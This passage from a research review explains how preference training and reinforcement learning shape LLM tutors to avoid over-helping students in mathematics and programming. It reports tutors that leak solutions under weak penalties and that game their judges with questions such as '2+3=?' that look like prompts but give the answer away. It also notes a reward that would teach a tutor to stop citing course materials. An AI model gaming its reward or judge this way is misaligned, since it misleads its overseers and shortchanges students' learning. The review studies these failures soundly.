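The original model had no real preference for either. Fine-tuning produced nearly all of the change, although Sonkar and colleagues write that preference training "dramatically optimizes this behavior". The figures for Mistral follow the same pattern.

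### Training on deliberately bad questions

In *Improving Socratic Question Generation using Data Augmentation and Preference Optimization*, Ashok Kumar and Lan (2024) used DPO on novices' Python bugs. They mention an earlier use in programming education, from 2023, in which Yann Hicke and colleagues trained on course forum answers and treated each answer's final edit as better than its drafts.

Ashok Kumar and Lan started from a published set of debugging conversations covering 38 problems, which lists several acceptable questions for each of the instructor's turns. They then used GPT-4 to write four kinds of bad questions as the rejected replies. The examples in this table are invented for the array program.

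| Kind | What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Draws attention away from the bug | "What would happen with twenty slots?" |
| Repeated | The tutor has already asked it | "What did you expect it to print?" |
| Direct | Reveals the bug | "Should your loop really start at 1?" |
| Premature | Suggests a change before the student has found the bug | "Have you tried starting `i` at 0?" |

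Direct and premature questions are a form of over-help. GPT-4 was surprisingly poor at writing bad questions. The researchers used a second GPT-4 prompt to check them and discarded the 27% it classed as good.

A 7-billion-parameter Code Llama model trained on 2,500 pairs was scored on how many word sequences its questions shared with the acceptable ones. Out of a maximum of 100, it scored 18.3 with DPO and 17.1 with fine-tuning alone, compared with 17.6 for GPT-4.

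These differences mean very little. The test set contained only 16 conversations, and the score is doubtful. The researchers who built the data set read the questions GPT-4 asked after reasoning step by step and judged them the best, yet those questions scored just 8.1. Ashok Kumar and Lan say their model effectively avoids invalid questions, but they support this with only a few examples and don't report how many invalid questions it asked.

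Petukhova and colleagues built their pairs in a similar way for mistakes in mathematics. GPT-5 wrote a good reply to a student's wrong solution, and GPT-4.1 wrote a version with one fault. The faulty version might contain a false statement, overlook the mistake, miss the underlying misconception, reveal the final answer or be unclear. This produced 29,390 pairs. The researchers gave the unclear replies half the usual weight, because many turned out to be harmless paraphrases.

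In principle, preference training lets developers choose which faults to train away and how strongly. GPT-5 judged only 12% of replies by Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to be free of factual errors before training. Fine-tuning raised this to 43%, but preference training with DPO then lowered it to 33%. When the prompt also stated whether the student's answer was right, the figures were 56% after fine-tuning and 58% after DPO. Including this information helped far more than DPO did, and a programming tutor can often obtain it automatically by running the student's code against tests.

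### Predicting the student's next answer

All these pairs depend on someone's idea of what a good reply looks like. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, added a guess about what the reply would do. They scored each possible tutor reply in a mathematics conversation like this:

```
score = λ × y + (1 − λ) × r
```

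A student model supplies y, the predicted probability that the student's next answer will be correct. GPT-4o supplies r, a rating of the reply's teaching quality, rescaled from 0 to 1. The weight λ sets the balance between y and r and is normally 0.5. Two replies formed a training pair only if their combined scores differed by more than 0.1.

Suppose the question about the loop has y = 0.6 and r = 0.9, and the finished repair has y = 0.9 and r = 0.3. The repair's y is higher because the student only has to copy it. With λ at 0.5, the question scores higher, 0.75 to 0.60. With λ at 1, the repair scores higher, 0.9 to 0.6, and DPO would train the model to over-help.

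The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's replies and then trained it on 9,662 pairs.

| Source of the reply | Predicted chance of a correct next answer | GPT-4o's rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | 45% | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 9.40 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on GPT-4o's replies | 47% | 8.93 |
| Llama, after DPO | 65% | 9.37 |

The trained model reached 65% mainly by setting smaller tasks. In a problem about strawberries that cost $50 a dozen and sold for $30 a half dozen, GPT-4o worked out the cost of half a dozen for the student, then asked for the total profit. The trained model asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?"

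That may be a good next step for someone who is struggling. But a tutor can always make a correct answer more likely by asking an easier question, and the student model can't reward a question that is harder now but more useful later. In the array program, "What is `i` on the first pass?" is easy and points towards the bug, while "Which number comes before 1?" is even easier but leaves all the thinking to the tutor.

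Two university students compared replies at 50 points in the conversations and preferred the trained model's on average. But their rankings of which reply would lead to a correct answer barely correlated with each other (0.06) or with the student model's predictions (0.08).

### Rewarding a whole conversation

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of replies, many of them written by other models. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) instead trained a tutor, Qwen2.5-7B, on its own conversations with a student played by another language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used 10,000 mathematics problems that the student model could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

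For each problem, the method has four steps:

1. The tutor and the simulated student hold eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns each.
2. After each conversation, the student model attempts the problem several times. The share of correct answers is its solve rate.
3. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the tutor leaked the solution and whether it was helpful. It judges each question twice, and one rejection is enough to fail the conversation.
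4. Training makes the tutor's words more likely in conversations that scored above the average of the eight, and less likely in the others.

The reward for a conversation is:

```
reward = solve rate − λ × (1 if any judgement was a rejection, otherwise 0)
```

Suppose the tutor gives away the answer in one conversation, and the student then solves the problem every time. In another, it gives only hints, and the student succeeds 40% of the time. With λ at 0.5, the reward is 0.5 for giving away the answer and 0.4 for hints, so training favours giving away the answer. With λ at 0.75, the reward for giving away the answer falls to 0.25, so training favours hints. In general, training favours giving away the answer whenever doing so raises the solve rate by more than λ.

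The researchers tested tutors trained with different weights on 500 new problems, and a model from another family judged the leaks.

| Tutor | Rise in solve rate, in percentage points | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
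| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with a tutoring prompt | 33.1 | 35.2% |

With no penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten conversations. Raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 0.5 cut leaks by 64 percentage points and lowered solving by about 5 points. Going from 0.5 to 1.5 cut leaks by another 20 points but lowered solving by twice as much as the first increase. The changes between these settings were uneven, and the tutor leaked more with λ at 1 than at 0.75, so chance differences between training runs probably matter too. A developer could not use this table to choose λ and expect the same leakage rate on another subject.

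The drop in the student model's success may not be a real loss, because the model attempted the same problem with the conversation still in view and could repeat any answer the tutor had stated. Most of the extra successes at λ = 0 are repeated answers of this kind. Macina and colleagues' later test, which uses a new problem and hides the tutor's words, avoids this flaw, but it did not by itself stop the tutor from leaking answers.

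Training can also produce a tutor that rarely leaks answers but helps little. When the researchers removed the solve rate from the reward and kept only the judgements, leaks fell to 3.4%, but the student's solve rate rose by only 7.6 points, less than with the untrained model.

Reinforcement learning reduced the model's own accuracy in mathematics less than fine-tuning did. On a set of school problems, the original model got 86.8% right, one of the tutors trained by reinforcement learning got 86.1%, and a version fine-tuned on accepted conversations got 79.5%. However, solving a problem is a different skill from replying correctly to a student's mistake. Petukhova and colleagues used GPT-5 to grade a tutor from this project, and only 40% of its replies were rated free of factual errors.

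### Which turn deserves the credit

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave every tutor turn in a conversation the same credit. If a tutor asks a useless question about the size of the array, then a good one about the first pass of the loop, and the student finds the bug, training makes both questions more likely.

Scoring every turn separately avoids this, but it can reward replies that look good and don't help the student progress. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pedagogical Principles*, tried to combine the two. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* describes their method as simulating how the conversation would continue after a reply and using the outcome when forming preference pairs. A textbook Socratic question would then lose to a plainer one if the student usually got further with the plainer one. Shi and colleagues also found that high scores for single turns do not guarantee an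 effective conversation, which is a good reason to distrust ratings of isolated replies.

*Sherpa* (2026) rewards the tutor for how much more successful a simulated student is after tutoring than without it. It also checks each turn for guidance and adaptation to the student, so a turn can fail even in a conversation that ended well. Both methods use simulation to assign credit more precisely, so that credit is only as reliable as the simulated student's reactions.

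### More than one goal

Song and colleagues trained EduAlign to be helpful, personalised and creative. They trained a reward model on examples that GPT-5 wrote and scored for 330 combinations of subject, age group and task. The reward model scores each reply from 0 to 5 on each of the three qualities.

EduAlign gives more credit for improving whichever quality is furthest from its maximum, whereas a simple average of the three scores would weight every point equally. If a group of eight replies averages 4 for helpfulness and 2 for creativity, a reply one point above average in creativity gets nearly three times as much credit as a reply one point above average in helpfulness. The method also reduces the credit for a reply that gains on one quality while losing on another.

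Education experts rated replies to 200 questions, mostly about schoolwork, and EduAlign had the highest average of the compared methods on all three qualities. This is decent evidence that the training did what Song and colleagues wanted. The result has little to do with over-help, because none of the three scores directly penalises doing the student's work. A friendly, well-adapted and inventive explanation of the array bug could score highly even if it ended with the corrected loop. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model already averaged 4.58 for helpfulness.

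### Letting the teacher choose the goal

Google's LearnLM makes the preferred reply depend on the teacher's instructions instead of fixing one goal for everyone. Its developers put teaching instructions into the prompts used for fine-tuning, and had people compare replies partly by how well they followed those instructions. The question about the loop should be preferred if the teacher has written "let students find their own bugs", but a full solution to a similar array program should be preferred to that question if the teacher has written "start with a worked example".

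Learning researchers disagree about how to teach beginners. Training a model to follow teachers' instructions accommodates different views, since a course could ask for worked examples in week two and hints in week eight without retraining the model. This approach takes more human work than training on synthetic pairs, because people have to compare many replies. It also depends on teachers writing suitable instructions, which many don't do.

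In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' test, LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked the solution in only 0.9% of conversations and had the highest score for teaching quality, but the student's solve rate rose by just 4.3 points. They suggest that the model may withhold too much. Another possible explanation, which the test can't separate from the first, is that LearnLM's questions would help a person but do little for a Llama model playing a student.

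*PIVOT* (Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses preference pairs to learn a set of numbers for each type of tutor move, such as giving a hint or inviting reflection. Adding these numbers to the model's internal calculations makes that move more likely without changing the model's weights, and the strength of the effect can be adjusted. In a study with 30 teachers, 22 preferred the steered conversations to ordinary ones with the same prompt, but no students were tested. For a programming course, an adjustable setting for hints might be easier to use than a paragraph of instructions.

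### A limit on help for every turn

Training changes how likely a model is to over-help, but it doesn't limit how much help a reply can give. In *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, Pisan (2026) built a tutor for two C++ data structures courses that sets this limit for each reply, without training the underlying model. The limit is one of eight levels of help, which range from encouragement, through a leading question and a description of the approach in words, to the full solution.

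Ordinary software chooses the rung that limits the reply, based on records of what the student has mastered. Stronger students get a lower limit, so they have to work out more for themselves. The software never reads the student's message, so a student cannot argue for a higher rung. A detector then removes solution code, and on risky turns a second model checks that the reply stays within the limit.

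Pisan tested the tutor on about two dozen scripted messages per run, from invented students who were honestly stuck, demanding code or trying to trick it. In the first run, about 77% of replies stayed within the limit. As Pisan fixed each kind of failure, a subtler one appeared. The tutor first wrote fragments of code. Once that was fixed, it named the exact bug in words, for example by stating which comparison sign the student should have used. In the final run, every reply stayed within the limit.

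A perfect score on 24 turns is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. Pisan had also repeatedly adjusted the system using the same kinds of messages, so it would probably do worse with real students.

Pisan's first run seemed to show only 54% compliance, because the model that audited the tutor's replies had not received the course materials and marked genuine citations as unsupported. A person noticed and corrected the mistake. If those verdicts had been the reward in reinforcement learning, the tutor would have raised its score by learning to stop citing the course materials.

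### What simulated students leave out

A simulated student makes this training practical. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' set-up can generate 80,000 conversations from its 10,000 problems, more than any university could arrange with real beginners. But the student model's weights stay fixed, so it doesn't learn in the ordinary sense. It does better after tutoring only because the conversation is now part of its input.

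A simulated student may also need too little help. A language model that plays a beginner who thinks C arrays start at 1 has been trained on thousands of correct explanations of array indexes. One vague hint may be enough for it to correct the mistake, while a real beginner would need three hints and a diagram. Training against such a student favours hints that are too thin, which is under-help. A student model that ignores hints and copies whatever it is given would push the tutor towards over-help.

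*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* cites teachers who found simulated students unrealistically attentive and consistent. It also cites comparisons that found simulated students make different errors from real learners and learn differently. Better prompts and more detailed student profiles do not guarantee a more realistic student. The survey also warns that a simulator may be good enough to rank problems by difficulty but useless for evaluating Socratic tutoring. Developers could at least train against one student model and test against several others, much as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did with their judges.

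The judges that score tutoring replies are also a weak point. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, built a small judge that beat larger general-purpose models. It agreed with people about which of two replies was better 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A score with that much error can be useful for comparing models, but it is riskier as a reward, because reinforcement learning searches for replies that score well, including those the judge overrates. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues saw a small version of this when tutors with a low penalty asked questions such as "2+3=?", which look like prompts but give away the last step.

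### Programming and real students

Mathematics dominates this work partly because it is easy to check whether a student's final number is right. Ashok Kumar and Lan are the only researchers described here who trained a tutor specifically on novices' broken programs, and they did not test whether its questions helped students. Sonkar and colleagues, Scarlatos and colleagues, and Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test their tutors on real students either, though the last two groups say clearly that such tests should be done.

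Programming should suit reinforcement learning at least as well, since a compiler and a set of tests can check a whole program. Training could reward the tutor when the student, without help, repairs a second array program, such as the version that stores `i + 5` in each slot. This would stop the tutor from earning reward by dictating the first repair, but it would not make the student model any more like a beginner.

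Reinforcement learning has helped real programming students in one trial, a five-month study in Taiwan by Chung and colleagues. But it was used there to adapt the choice of practice problems, and both groups had the same tutor.
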